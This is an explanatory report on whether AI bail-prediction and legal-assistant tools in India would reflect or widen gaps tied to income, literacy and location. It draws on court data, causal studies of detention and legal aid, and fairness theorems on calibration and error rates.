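# Predicting Case Outcomes from Income, Literacy and Location: AI Legal Assistants and Unequal Access to Justice

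## What these tools predict and from what

An AI legal assistant is software that answers legal questions or forecasts case outcomes for defendants, lawyers or courts. Some assistants only explain the law or draft documents. Others estimate the chance that a judge will grant bail, or that a person will stay in jail until trial. Developers usually build these forecasts from facts about the case, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. They could also add socio-economic inputs, meaning the defendant's income, occupation, literacy and place of residence.

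A poor defendant can do worse in court for reasons unrelated to the offence, so a forecast that uses income may be accurate because the system is unequal. It is hard to tell whether such a forecast only describes the inequality or adds to it. The problem is easy to see in India, where several bail predictors are open to the public and about 76% of prisoners are awaiting trial, according to India Justice Report figures in LatestLY's *MHA asks states union territories to provide financial assistance from central fund*.

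### Two defendants, from arrest to trial

Two hypothetical men live in the same Indian district. Both are 30 and have no criminal record. Police arrest them on the same charge, which carries at most three years in prison, and the evidence against each is the same. One is a day labourer who can read only a little and lives four hours by bus from the court. The other is a graduate on a monthly salary who lives ten minutes away.

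Police must bring each man before a magistrate within 24 hours. The magistrate can then extend custody during the investigation, up to a limit of 60 or 90 days depending on the offence. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses bills, describes these rules in its brief on the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), which replaced the 1973 criminal procedure code. Police must also tell an arrested person the grounds of arrest. Reformers had recommended giving the grounds in writing, in a language the person understands, but the 2023 bill kept the old wording. Written grounds would help the graduate more than the labourer, who needs someone to read the papers to him.

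Bail is release before trial on conditions meant to bring the defendant back to court. Defendants have a right to bail if the offence is "bailable". If it is "non-bailable", the judge decides, and many defendants do get bail despite the label. Suppose both men face a non-bailable charge.

PRS Legislative Research explains that detention before conviction exists to keep the accused available for trial and to stop them tampering with evidence, so it is unnecessary if the court can secure both in another way. To a judge deciding whether to detain someone, a salaried job and a nearby address look like signs that the person will return for trial. A labourer who moves between building sites may have no payslip or lease to show. His occupation and how far away he lives can therefore count against him even if nobody mentions his income.

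Now suppose the judge grants bail to both, on condition that each finds a surety, a person who promises to pay a set sum if the defendant absconds. This is money bail, release that depends on someone paying or guaranteeing a sum. The graduate calls his brother, who agrees to be his surety, and goes home that evening. The labourer knows nobody with enough money, so he stays in jail despite being granted bail. Custody before trial is called pretrial detention, and Indian officials call someone in his position an undertrial prisoner.

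Indian law partly addresses this. In bailable cases, if an indigent person has no surety, Indian Kanoon's *Section 478 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* requires police or the court to release them on their own bond, which is a promise to appear. A commentary, *BNSS Section 478 in what cases bail to be taken*, adds that anyone who cannot give bail within a week of arrest counts as indigent. This rule does not apply to the labourer because his charge is non-bailable.

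He might qualify for public money instead. Under the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Revised Guidelines and SOP for implementation of “Support to Poor Prisoners” Scheme* (2025), the jail alerts the district legal aid authority if a prisoner is still inside seven days after a court has granted bail. Then:

- A lawyer, paralegal volunteer or similar visitor checks whether he has money in his prison savings account and reports within five days.
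- A district committee has five days from the report to direct the release of funds, normally up to 50,000 rupees.
- The money should reach the court within five days of the decision.
- If the surety is above 50,000 rupees and the committee declines to pay more, a legal aid lawyer can ask a court to lower it.

Under those limits, a person granted bail can spend up to 22 more days in jail even if every office meets its deadline. Many offices seem to miss theirs. The ministry's covering letter describes implementation in many states as "inadequate and sub-optimal". People accused under certain laws, including those on drugs and money laundering, cannot use the scheme.

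If the scheme does not help him, he may eventually get bail because of the time he has served. A first-time offender can get bail after serving one-third of the maximum sentence, which is one year on this charge. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reform for freedom* leaflet, the jail superintendent is responsible for making the application, which should help a prisoner who cannot write one. The rule has exceptions, including one for people with more than one case pending.

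A lawyer matters at all of these stages. The graduate can pay for one, but the labourer will probably rely on legal aid, which the state provides free to people who qualify, and he first has to know that it exists. The National Legal Services Authority holds camps in jails to tell prisoners about free legal aid and their right to bail, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. Getting this help may well change the result of his case. *Justice for all?* (Bharti and Lehne, 2025) uses the staggered opening of more than 750 legal aid clinics in Indian prisons to compare outcomes across over 13 million criminal cases. Defendants with access to a clinic were more likely to get a favourable outcome, including acquittal.

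Reaching a lawyer also takes time. *Nyay-Sahayak* (Pardey, Oberoi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an ordinary legal document takes about eight hours of travel and consultation to prepare, and that a rural worker loses roughly 200 rupees a day in wages. The labourer similarly loses time and wages to court dates after his release. If he misses a required date, it is recorded as a failure to appear, whether he fled or could not afford the bus.

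Some of that risk depends more on the court's arrangements than on the person. In *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, a review of the field, Tashea (2026) notes that failures to appear fell when courts moved hearings online during the pandemic, but people without lawyers found the system harder to navigate. Tashea also reports promising results from reminders by postcard, phone and text message.

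### Forecasting the court or forecasting the defendant

Most of the public Indian bail tools make decision predictions, which are forecasts of what a court will do, such as grant or refuse bail. A risk prediction is a forecast of what a defendant will do, such as miss a court date or get arrested again. *AI-powered risk assessment in bail decisions* (Surbhi, Malik and Singh, 2026) explores bringing risk prediction into Indian bail hearings.

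People easily confuse risk predictions with decision predictions because both can use the same inputs and produce a percentage for a defendant. But the same input can represent different things. In a risk prediction, the labourer's distance from court represents the difficulty of getting there, which a bus fare or a video link might remove. In a decision prediction, it represents how judges have treated people who live far away. If those judges were wrong to distrust such people, an accurate decision prediction will repeat their mistake.

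"Detained" is also ambiguous. It covers people whom a judge denied bail and people who were granted bail but could not pay it. A tool that forecasts only the ruling could correctly predict that the labourer will get bail, and he could still spend the next month in jail because he cannot pay.

So the forecast "likely to be detained" means different things depending on who receives it:

- The labourer may take it as the court's answer given in advance and not apply at all. If the real obstacle is the surety, that is a bad mistake, and a more specific warning would have sent him looking for a guarantor.
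- His lawyer can use it as a prompt to collect proof of address, ask for release on a personal bond or argue for a lower sum. A lawyer with far too many clients might instead use it to decide whose case to neglect.
- For the judge it is mostly a summary of what other judges did in cases that looked similar. That is no legal reason to detain anyone. A judge who mistakes it for a risk prediction will treat earlier detentions, some of them caused by poverty, as evidence that this man is likely to run.

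The *Bail Reckoner Project*, a team's response to a challenge from India's Department of Justice, reproduces a government brief asking for a single tool that would show undertrial prisoners whether they qualify for bail, help legal aid providers with applications, and help judges evaluate cases faster. Kerala's High Court adopted a policy in 2025 that prohibits AI as a substitute for decision-making or legal reasoning in the district courts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026), a survey of AI in Indian criminal justice.

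Tools that predict decisions can also be used to scrutinize courts. Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* describes a tool for United States federal courts, built by researchers and civil liberties advocates. It estimates the chance of an unusually long sentence from details that should not matter, such as the race and gender of the judge and the defendant. A high score warns that the sentence may be biased. Income and literacy might be used in the same way. If they help predict which of many otherwise similar cases end in a refusal of bail, someone should find out why.

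### Three ways to produce a forecast

One way to build such a tool is to fit a statistical model to records of past cases. The developer starts with a table that has one row per case, one column per fact and the outcome in the last column. In logistic regression, a common and simple method, the computer gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a total *z*, and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It chooses the weights that best fit the past outcomes. Income would enter as rupees per month, occupation as a category, literacy as a yes or no (or years of schooling), and residence as a district or a distance from court.

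A tool can use income, literacy or location directly only if someone has recorded them. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) drew the dataset for the Indian Bail Prediction System (*IBPS*) from High Court judgments. Its 13 variables include age, health and criminal history, but not income, occupation, literacy or address. Even when a dataset omits a fact, another input may carry information about it. Such an input is called a proxy, and an address is often a proxy for income.

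**A language model given a case description.** A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. It doesn't need the facts of a case arranged in columns. A user can type that the accused is a day labourer who cannot read and lives 90 kilometres from the court, then ask about his chances. This kind of use is plausible. DW reports that in March 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court paused a bail hearing to ask the chatbot ChatGPT a question.

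The convenience makes the inputs hard to control, because anything in the description may affect the answer, including details the user added by accident or a writing style that suggests little schooling. The user also can't reliably tell from the reply how much the word "labourer" affected it. The method overlaps with the first one, since a developer can train a language model further on past bail cases.

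In a simulation with invented people, the researcher makes up the socio-economic facts in realistic proportions. For *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 characters per experiment from national statistics on income, education, age, religion and other traits. They drew related traits together, so that each character's education fit their income. A language model then played each character in a situation with two legal options and one illegal one, and the researchers counted the choices. For a bail simulation, a researcher would have to add occupation, reading ability and distance from court, then write in the judge, the surety demand and the bus journey. If the researcher leaves out the bus journey, distance will affect the results only through the language model's assumptions about rural people.

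### What the existing tools take in

The developer Rai has put an Indian bail predictor online for educational and research use. Users fill in a four-step form. In the first two steps, they enter contact and personal details, including sex, and then the court. In the third, they enter the police case details, with the sections of law, a short account of events in ordinary words and the seriousness of the charge. The fourth covers custody and the investigation. The form has no headings for income, occupation or literacy. The site returns a prediction from LegalBERT, a language model specialised in legal text, along with generated judicial reasoning.

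*Indian Bail Prediction System (IBPS)*, by Patel, Raj and colleagues, describes a chatbot version of the system in which the user uploads a case document or answers guided questions and receives a decision, reasons, a confidence score and any bail conditions. The Department of Justice brief for the Bail Reckoner comes a little closer to the labourer's problem because its inputs include surety bonds and identity checks, along with the charges, time served and risk of escape. However, it requires the surety to be listed, which is different from estimating whether the labourer can find one.

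If the two men filled in Rai's form carefully, their entries might be nearly identical, and so might their forecasts. That may be fair for the hearing itself, but the labourer would get no warning about what happens afterwards.

No published evaluation appears to exist, in India or elsewhere, of a legal assistant that takes income, occupation, literacy and location together. Several tools and proposals come close. The app on Google's *A.I. E-Justice* page takes the user's location and type of legal problem, but returns legal information without a forecast. Nyay-Sahayak offers voice input to people who read little, but it drafts documents and does not predict outcomes, and the results Pardey and colleagues give for it are projections and simulations. *AI and access to justice* (Long and Palmer, 2024) proposes a publicly funded adviser that would rate the prospects of potential litigants' claims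 from "poor" to "strong", but does not present a finished system. OxRec uses income and neighbourhood deprivation to estimate whether a released prisoner will reoffend, but it is a risk tool for professionals.

This gap extends beyond bail. Tashea finds that evaluations of justice technology seldom show whether a product improved anyone's outcome, and that many rely on efficiency measures or user numbers. Evidence about the four-input assistant has to come from studies of its parts.

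### Reflecting a gap and amplifying it

Suppose that courts in some district detain 60 of every 100 labourers before trial and 40 of every 100 graduates on comparable charges, a gap of 20 percentage points. A forecast reflects this gap if it predicts one no larger, and amplifies it if it predicts a larger one, for instance by marking 75 of every 100 labourers and 35 of every 100 graduates as likely to be detained. A forecast that reflects the gap can still be unfair, because even an accurate forecast can spread its errors unequally between the two groups.

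A tool can also amplify a gap in a way that comparing its forecasts with old records won't reveal. It might predict the 20-point gap exactly, but labourers who see a discouraging forecast might then stop applying for bail, or busy lawyers might spend less time on their cases. As a result, 65 of every 100 labourers might be in jail before trial the next year. Using the tool would have widened the gap, yet if a developer retrained the model on the new cases, it would still look accurate.

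## What court data show about income, literacy, place and outcomes

The 20-point gap between labourers and graduates is a made-up figure, and the main Indian sources lack the data to calculate the real one. Prison statistics record the schooling of people in jail, but not of people the courts released. The national court database covers both groups but does not show who was in jail. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, often in other countries. Some studies show only that poor people do worse, which could have many explanations. Others show that a specific factor, such as time in jail before trial or having a different lawyer, changes the result.

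### Schooling and time in Indian jails

India had 371,440 undertrial prisoners at the end of 2024, 72.6% of its prison population. The share peaked at 77.1% in 2021. Many publications still quote 76%, which matches the 2020 data. The 2024 figures come from the National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles India's crime and prison statistics, as reported in The News Minute's *Who are India's 371,000 prisoners awaiting trial*. Fewer than a quarter of the undertrials were illiterate, another 40% had not reached Class 10, and 7.4% were graduates. In Delhi, 4,657 of 17,178 undertrials were illiterate, about 27%, according to Rediff's *Delhi Prisons Exceed Capacity, Majority Of Inmates Are Undertrials* (2026).

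Around 2000, two in five Indian undertrials were illiterate. That share has since fallen, but literacy rose nationwide over the same period, so the fall is weak evidence of how courts treat people who cannot read.

The Law Commission of India wrote in 2017 that literacy is a "useful proxy" for prisoners' economic status, because nobody records the status itself. The proxy is reasonable for describing a prison population but less helpful for forecasting. If literacy stands in for income, a model cannot distinguish a labourer who stayed in jail because he could not read the bail order from one who stayed because he could not find a surety, and the two need different help.

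A count on a single day also gives extra weight to people who stay a long time. About 1.5 million undertrials got bail during 2024, roughly four times the number in jail at the end of the year. If 100 literate and 100 illiterate men enter a jail every month on similar charges, and the literate men stay for one month and the illiterate men for three, the jail will hold 100 literate and 300 illiterate men on a typical day. A high share of illiterate prisoners could therefore result from whom the police arrest, whom judges release or how long people take to get out. The official figures do not separate these causes.

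Nearly 30,000 undertrials, 8.1% of the total, had spent more than three years in custody, up from 2.5% in 1998. The rule that might eventually free the labourer, which allows release after part of the maximum sentence, has done little to reduce this number. In 2024 officials identified 968 undertrials as eligible under the rule, and 627 of them were released.

### Bail that people do not pay

American data show more clearly how money keeps people in jail. *The US Pretrial System*, a review by Dobbie and Yang (2021), reports that in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 34% of felony defendants stayed in jail because they did not pay their bail, while judges refused release to only 4%. So about nine in ten of the detained defendants, like the labourer, had been offered release.

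*The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) cites an estimate that in New York City in 2013, 46% of misdemeanour defendants and 30% of felony defendants stayed in jail because they were "unable or unwilling" to post bail of $500 or less. Probably few of them were unwilling. Among people detained in Philadelphia and Miami, only 32% had worked in the formal sector in the year before their arrest, and their average formal income was $4,524 a year. That figure excludes cash work, so some of them were less poor than it suggests.

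None of this isolates the effect of poverty, because poorer defendants might also have longer records or face more serious charges. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar people with different amounts of money. Economists have had more success with the related question of how detention affects the people detained.

### What detention does to a case and a job

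Judges try to detain the people they think are riskier, so comparing detained defendants with released ones does not answer that question. But some courts assign defendants to bail judges roughly at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) gives an example from Philadelphia, where a person accused of shoplifting is 30 percentage points more likely to be detained before trial if they appear before the magistrate who is strictest on shoplifting instead of the most lenient one. The defendants each magistrate sees are alike on average, so later differences between the groups should come from the magistrate.

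The calculation is simple in outline. Suppose that a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge detains 40 of every 100. Suppose also that the strict judge's defendants have a conviction rate 1.4 points higher. Then

effect of detention = difference in convictions ÷ difference in detentions = 1.4 ÷ 10 = 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. Ten extra detentions went with 1.4 extra convictions.

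This works only if the bail judge affects the verdict solely through detention, which is plausible where a different judge handles the trial. It also requires that a lenient judge would release anyone whom a strict judge would release. Philadelphia's magistrates do not fully meet this condition, since the one who is most lenient on shoplifting is the strictest on robbery. Stevenson therefore also uses differences in how the same magistrate treats different charges.

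Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, applied the method to more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because more people pleaded guilty. Pleading guilty can be the quickest way out of jail for someone who has already been held for at least as long as their likely sentence. Stevenson found a smaller effect in Philadelphia alone, 6.6 percentage points on a conviction rate of about 50%, again mostly through guilty pleas.

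The two studies agree less on punishment. Goldin and colleagues found that detention had little effect on whether a defendant went to prison or jail after the case, but Stevenson estimated that it added 140 days to the sentence.

Dobbie and Yang report that studies of New York City and the federal courts also find that detention hurts a defendant's case. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

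Detention also seems to reduce employment. Goldin and colleagues estimate that it lowered the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points. Slides from Brookings (2021) report a standard error of 5.7 points, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. Detention is much more likely to have reduced employment than not, but the data do not rule out zero effect. Dobbie and Yang's estimate that three days in jail cost a person $29,000 over a working life comes from the same imprecise results.

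Detention also has benefits. It cut missed court dates by 15.6 percentage points and arrests before the end of the case by 18.9 points, though it raised arrests afterwards by 12.1 points. Requiring money for release may do little to get people to court. When Philadelphia sharply reduced its use of money bail without changing how many people it released, missed court dates did not rise significantly.

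All these estimates describe defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release. These defendants make up about 13% of the Philadelphia and Miami sample and more often face minor or nonviolent charges. The method cannot show how detention affects someone whom every judge would detain.

The effect on pleas can make a prediction tool's data misleading. If the labourer pleads guilty to get out of jail, he will have a criminal record at his next arrest, and the graduate will not. Bail models commonly use criminal records. His exists partly because he could not find a surety, though it appears to reflect only his conduct. If he lost his job while in jail, the same would be true of his occupation. This may matter less in India, where guilty pleas are fairly rare.

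The employment result depended on linking court files to tax records. In *The data revolution in justice*, Ramos-Maqueda and Chen describe how courts elsewhere could link case data to tax, police and prison records, and warn about privacy and databases that miss some cases. In India, linking bail orders to prison registers would at least show how many people stay in jail after a judge grants them bail.

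### What a lawyer changes

Income can also affect a case through the lawyer a person can afford. In New South Wales, Australia, nearly everyone who applies for legal aid on a serious charge gets a lawyer, because the state refuses aid only to people it thinks can pay for one. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (Martinenghi, 2026) linked applications made between 2012 and 2021 to their results in court. Courts jailed 58% of the applicants who received aid and 43% of those left without it after a refusal or termination. But the second group had about twice the weekly income and fewer disabilities, so the lawyers may not have caused the 15-point gap.

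The means test has limits on income and assets, but staff can depart from them. They may refuse someone whose spending suggests undeclared money, or help someone over the limit who would otherwise suffer hardship. Martinenghi had the facts that staff used, more than 70 of them, but not the weight that staff gave to each. The study recovers those weights with double machine learning:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates each applicant's chance of refusal from the recorded facts.
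2. Another forest predicts the court outcome from the same facts.
3. The method compares refused applicants with similar applicants who got aid, and uses the outcome predictions to correct for remaining differences. Each forest makes predictions only for cases outside the data that trained it, so that it cannot simply memorise the answers.

Applicants who failed the test and hired a private lawyer were 9.7 percentage points less likely to go to jail than if they had relied on legal aid, with a 95% range of 7.1 to 12.3 points. They were also 5 points less likely to plead guilty to their most serious charge. The private lawyers were probably not expensive, since their clients had little enough money to apply for aid. When people who represented themselves are included, being refused aid lowered the chance of jail by 8.1 points.

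Among people who went to jail, those with private lawyers served nearly six months longer than those with public lawyers. Averaged over everyone, including people who got no jail time, the difference was about half a month and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Martinenghi treats the six-month gap as a correlation. If private lawyers keep clients who would have received short sentences out of jail, their clients who are still jailed will have longer sentences on average, even if no lawyer made anyone's sentence longer. Martinenghi also suggests that busy public lawyers settle more cases by plea, accepting some jail time in return for a shorter term.

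The causal claim holds only if the records include every important difference between the groups. About 56% of the refused applicants had applied through a private lawyer, compared with 1% of those who received aid. This is a little worrying because people who already have a lawyer may have other advantages that the records miss. Martinenghi calculates that a hidden factor as strong as this difference would not overturn the result. Only one as strong as all the income variables combined could do so, and only in the worst case. The finding is therefore fairly convincing for the people in the data, who do not include Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander defendants.

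This finding is about lawyers, though, and only indirectly about income. A forecast based on the defendant's income might pick up the difference, but one based on the type of lawyer would be more useful because a court or legal aid office can change the lawyer.

Bharti and Lehne studied legal clinics in Indian prisons, where prisoners otherwise had very little legal help. In the three years after a clinic opened, favourable outcomes rose by 2.3 percentage points, and acquittals rose by 3.2 points relative to convictions. The share of cases that judges dismissed at an early stage rose by 2.4 points, or about 10%. Before the clinics opened, results in their districts had moved in parallel with results in districts still waiting for one, which makes it more believable that the clinics caused the later difference. The gains came in simple cases, and Bharti and Lehne think the clinics helped mainly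 by getting information from the prisoner to the lawyer.

The effect on a prisoner who used a clinic was probably larger, because these averages include defendants who were never in jail. The clinics made no detectable difference to the number of bail applications or the share that judges granted. The early dismissals, though not the bail results, offer some encouragement to anyone who wants to build an AI legal assistant for prisoners.

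The Indian and Australian results are compatible. Legal aid can be much better than nothing and still be worse than a private lawyer.

### Differences between places

Undertrials were 87.2% of prisoners in Bihar at the end of 2024 and 80.8% in Maharashtra, according to The News Minute. A high share does not necessarily mean that courts are strict about bail, because it also depends on how many convicts a state has and how long they serve. Delhi's undertrial share was 88%, yet *Confused Purposes and Inconsistent Adjudication* (Surendranath and Andrew, 2024) reports that its Sessions Courts, which hear serious criminal cases, granted bail in 70% of theft cases and 54% of rape cases in a sample from 2017 to 2019.

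The bail rates cover only people who applied to those courts, and the orders do not show earlier attempts to get bail. Surendranath and Andrew point out that existing data cannot show whether the main reason undertrials are in jail is that judges refused them bail, that they could not meet the bail conditions, or that they never applied. Only a refusal would appear in the orders as a failure to get bail.

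The orders also give little reasoning. Judges who refused bail relied heavily on presumed guilt and the seriousness of the offence, and they repeated stock arguments. Even if a defendant's job or address affected the decision, a model trained on such orders would have little chance of learning how.

Delay depends partly on local resources. Bharti and Lehne cite official records requested by Amnesty International, which show that undertrial prisoners missed court 82,334 times between September 2014 and February 2015 because there were not enough police escorts. Only 154 prisons answered the request. A model might associate a district with longer cases and present this as a fact about a defendant who lives there, even though the remedy would be more escorts.

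American counties differ in which defendants they detain as well as how many. According to Dobbie and Yang, Harris County, Texas, is 34% more likely to detain Black defendants than white defendants with the same recorded characteristics, while Baltimore County, Maryland, is 1% less likely. A model that pooled the two counties would not describe either one accurately.

Dobbie and Yang also find that in counties where the detention rate rose by 10 percentage points between 2000 and 2009, poverty tended to rise by 1.41 points and employment to fall by 2.06 points. They call this analysis exploratory. Detention could make a county poorer, poverty could lead to more detention, or a factory closure could cause both. If detention is even partly to blame, a model that uses a defendant's address is using information that partly reflects how courts treated other people in the county.

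### Whether judges favour their own group

Muslims were 18.8% of Indian undertrials in 2024, more than their share of the population, which Bharti and Lehne put at 14.2%. Judges may not be responsible for the difference, because police decide whom to arrest. In a survey mentioned by The News Minute, half of Indian police personnel thought Muslims were "naturally prone" to crime.

Adjusting for more facts does not necessarily settle whether judges are biased. Suppose judges treat a payslip as a sign of reliability, and one group has fewer payslips. A researcher who ignores payslips may mistake a legitimate consideration for prejudice, but adjusting for them may hide an unjustified rule that hurts people in informal work. Dobbie and Yang describe both errors in research on race.

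Chance assignment also helps test whether judges favour defendants of their own religion or gender, because it sends similar defendants to judges who share these traits and to judges who do not. Ash and colleagues, who compiled the case records used in the Indian legal aid study, made this comparison and found effects close to zero for both religion and gender. This is good evidence against such favouritism. The comparison cannot detect a prejudice that all judges share, because the defendant would do equally badly before any of them.

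The legal aid clinics helped Hindu and Muslim defendants by similar amounts. Bharti and Lehne also argue that unequal resources and representation can cause excessive convictions among the poor even when judges are unbiased. The table shows the extent of the evidence for each of the four inputs.

| Input | Outcome measured | Size of the gap | Causal effect shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Jail sentence on a serious charge, New South Wales (Martinenghi) | 9.7 points lower with a private lawyer than with legal aid | Yes for the type of lawyer, if the records capture the relevant differences; no for income itself |
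| Occupation | Formal work in the year before arrest, among people detained in Philadelphia and Miami (Dobbie and Yang) | 32% had worked; no matching figure for released defendants | No; there is imprecise evidence that detention reduces later employment |
| Literacy | Illiteracy among Indian undertrials, end of 2024 (The News Minute) | Under 25%; no matching figure for released defendants | No |
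| Place of residence | Undertrial share of prisoners, end of 2024 (The News Minute) | 87.2% in Bihar, 72.6% nationally | No |
| Place of residence | Acquittals relative to convictions after a prison clinic opens in the district (Bharti and Lehne) | 3.2 points higher | Yes for the clinic; no for living in the district |

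## Why an accurate prediction can still be unfair

With better court data, a developer could forecast detention more accurately, but the forecast could still be unfair to the labourer. A judge might read it as a forecast of something else, or its errors might fall mostly on people like him. It might depend on his poverty even after the developer removes his income from the data. It could also change the outcomes that later versions of the model learn from. Simple arithmetic explains most of these problems, and the worked examples below use invented numbers.

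### Detention is not danger

Suppose a court has 1,000 poorer and 1,000 better-off defendants, and 10% of each group would miss court if released. Judges set cash bail for all of them, but 60% of the poorer group and 10% of the better-off group cannot pay it and stay in jail.

A model trained on these records will forecast a 60% chance of detention for a poorer defendant and 10% for a better-off one. Both figures are right and will still be right next year if nothing changes. But suppose a judge mistakes them for the chance of missing court, which is 10% in both groups. If ability to pay is unrelated to reliability, 540 of the 600 poorer people in jail would have come back to court. A judge who refused bail to the whole poorer group because of this mistake would also jail the 400 who could have paid, 360 of whom would have returned.

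The model does not need to be changed. A legal aid office could use the same 60% figure to decide where to look for people who need help with a surety.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study the general problem of label bias, which arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Their main example is arrest, which risk models commonly use in place of offending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as law-abiding may therefore have offended again, and if police catch offenders in one group more often, a fairness check that uses arrests will also be misleading. Records of missed court dates have a different defect,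 since someone in jail cannot miss one.

Even a legal aid office could choose the wrong target. Suppose it can fund one surety and must choose between two prisoners. The first has a 90% chance of staying in jail because the judge is almost sure to refuse him bail, and the money would lower that to 88%. The labourer has a 60% chance, which the money would lower to 15%. If the office ranks people by risk, it will spend the money on the first man and achieve almost nothing. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, contrast this with ranking people by how much the help would improve their outcome, which is 2 percentage points for the first man and 45 for the labourer. They acknowledge that ranking by risk is easier and expresses a commitment to those who are worst off. Improvement seems the better target for a small bail fund, though the office would need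 evidence of what its grants achieve.

### The same score, different errors

Now suppose the target is right and the tool does forecast missed court dates. It gives everyone a score of either 60% or 20%, and the court treats 60% as high. The tool is calibrated in both groups, meaning that in each group, 60% of the people who score 60% would miss court, as would 20% of those who score 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
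|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| Score 60% | 500, of whom 300 would miss court | 250, of whom 150 would miss court |
| Score 20% | 500, of whom 100 would miss court | 750, of whom 150 would miss court |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25% | 150/300 = 50% |

The false positive rate is the share of high scores among people who would have come to court, and the false negative rate is the share of low scores among people who would have missed it. A person who would have come to court is more than twice as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B, even though a high score means the same risk of missing court in both groups.

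Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates lead to unequal punishment. If a high score adds 30 days in jail, reliable people in group A will spend an average of 10 extra days in jail and reliable people in group B about 4. The difference is 30 days multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score instead brings a free bus ticket to court, the extra false positives give group A a small benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses this point, which makes an error rate hard to judge without knowing what the court will do with the score.

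Could a better designer get rid of the difference? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that in general the answer is no. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

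A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same outcome rate. In the example, people who would miss court have an average score of 50% in group A and 40% in group B. People who would attend have an average score of 33% in group A and 26% in group B.

The reason is short. Let *p* be a group's outcome rate, *x* the average score of its members who have the outcome, and *y* the average score of those who do not. If the tool is calibrated, the group's average score equals its outcome rate:

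px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a tool nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions must be nearly perfect or the groups must have nearly equal rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge's estimates.

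Chouldechova proves a related result for tools that only sort people into high and low. Both papers came out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score that passed one fairness test and failed another. If PPV is the share of high-scoring people who do have the outcome, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different outcome rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the tool has no false positives. Suppose the designer in the example keeps PPV at 60% in both groups and lowers group A's false positive rate to group B's 14%. Group A's false negative rate would then be about 68%, so the tool would miss about two-thirds of the people in that group it is meant to find. In the Florida data that Chouldechova examined, the same adjustment would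 have raised the false negative rate among Black defendants to around 70%. Letting PPV differ slightly between the groups does less harm, and Chouldechova suggests that this may sometimes be the best choice.

Later work has extended these results. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), researchers have shown that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask how much unfairness has to remain. For a tool that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that

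unfairness to be shared out = mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

The left side adds up miscalibration within groups and differences in average scores between groups, each weighted by the number of people it affects. In the example, the right side is 0.19 × 0.11, or about 0.02. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move this total from one form of unfairness to another, and one that reduces accuracy makes the total larger.

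Greater accuracy shrinks the gap in false positive rates. If the tool could give calibrated scores of 90% and 10% to the same two groups, their false positive rates would be about 6% and 4%, and the gap would fall from 19 points to about 3. This is a reason to gather more relevant facts about each defendant rather than adjust the scores afterwards. Greater accuracy does not help if the tool is predicting the wrong thing, however. A small overall gap also does not prove that a tool is fair, because unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other.

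### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a tool unfair. In the paper's example, everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Room A has twelve coins labelled 75% and eight labelled 12.5%. Room B has ten labelled 60% and ten labelled 40%. Half the coins in each room should land heads.

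The best possible predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance of heads is above 50%. If the coins land as their labels suggest, its false positive rate is 30% and its false negative rate is 10% in room A, while both rates are 40% in room B. The errors differ because room B has more borderline coins. Yet the predictor ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers, calibration within groups is the only one that this predictor cannot violate.

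The example shows that a gap in error rates does not prove that a tool is unfair. But a labourer's job, address and savings are much less like a randomly assigned coin. Hedden accepts that real groups differ from rooms in this way, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. A reply to Hedden, summarised by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today.

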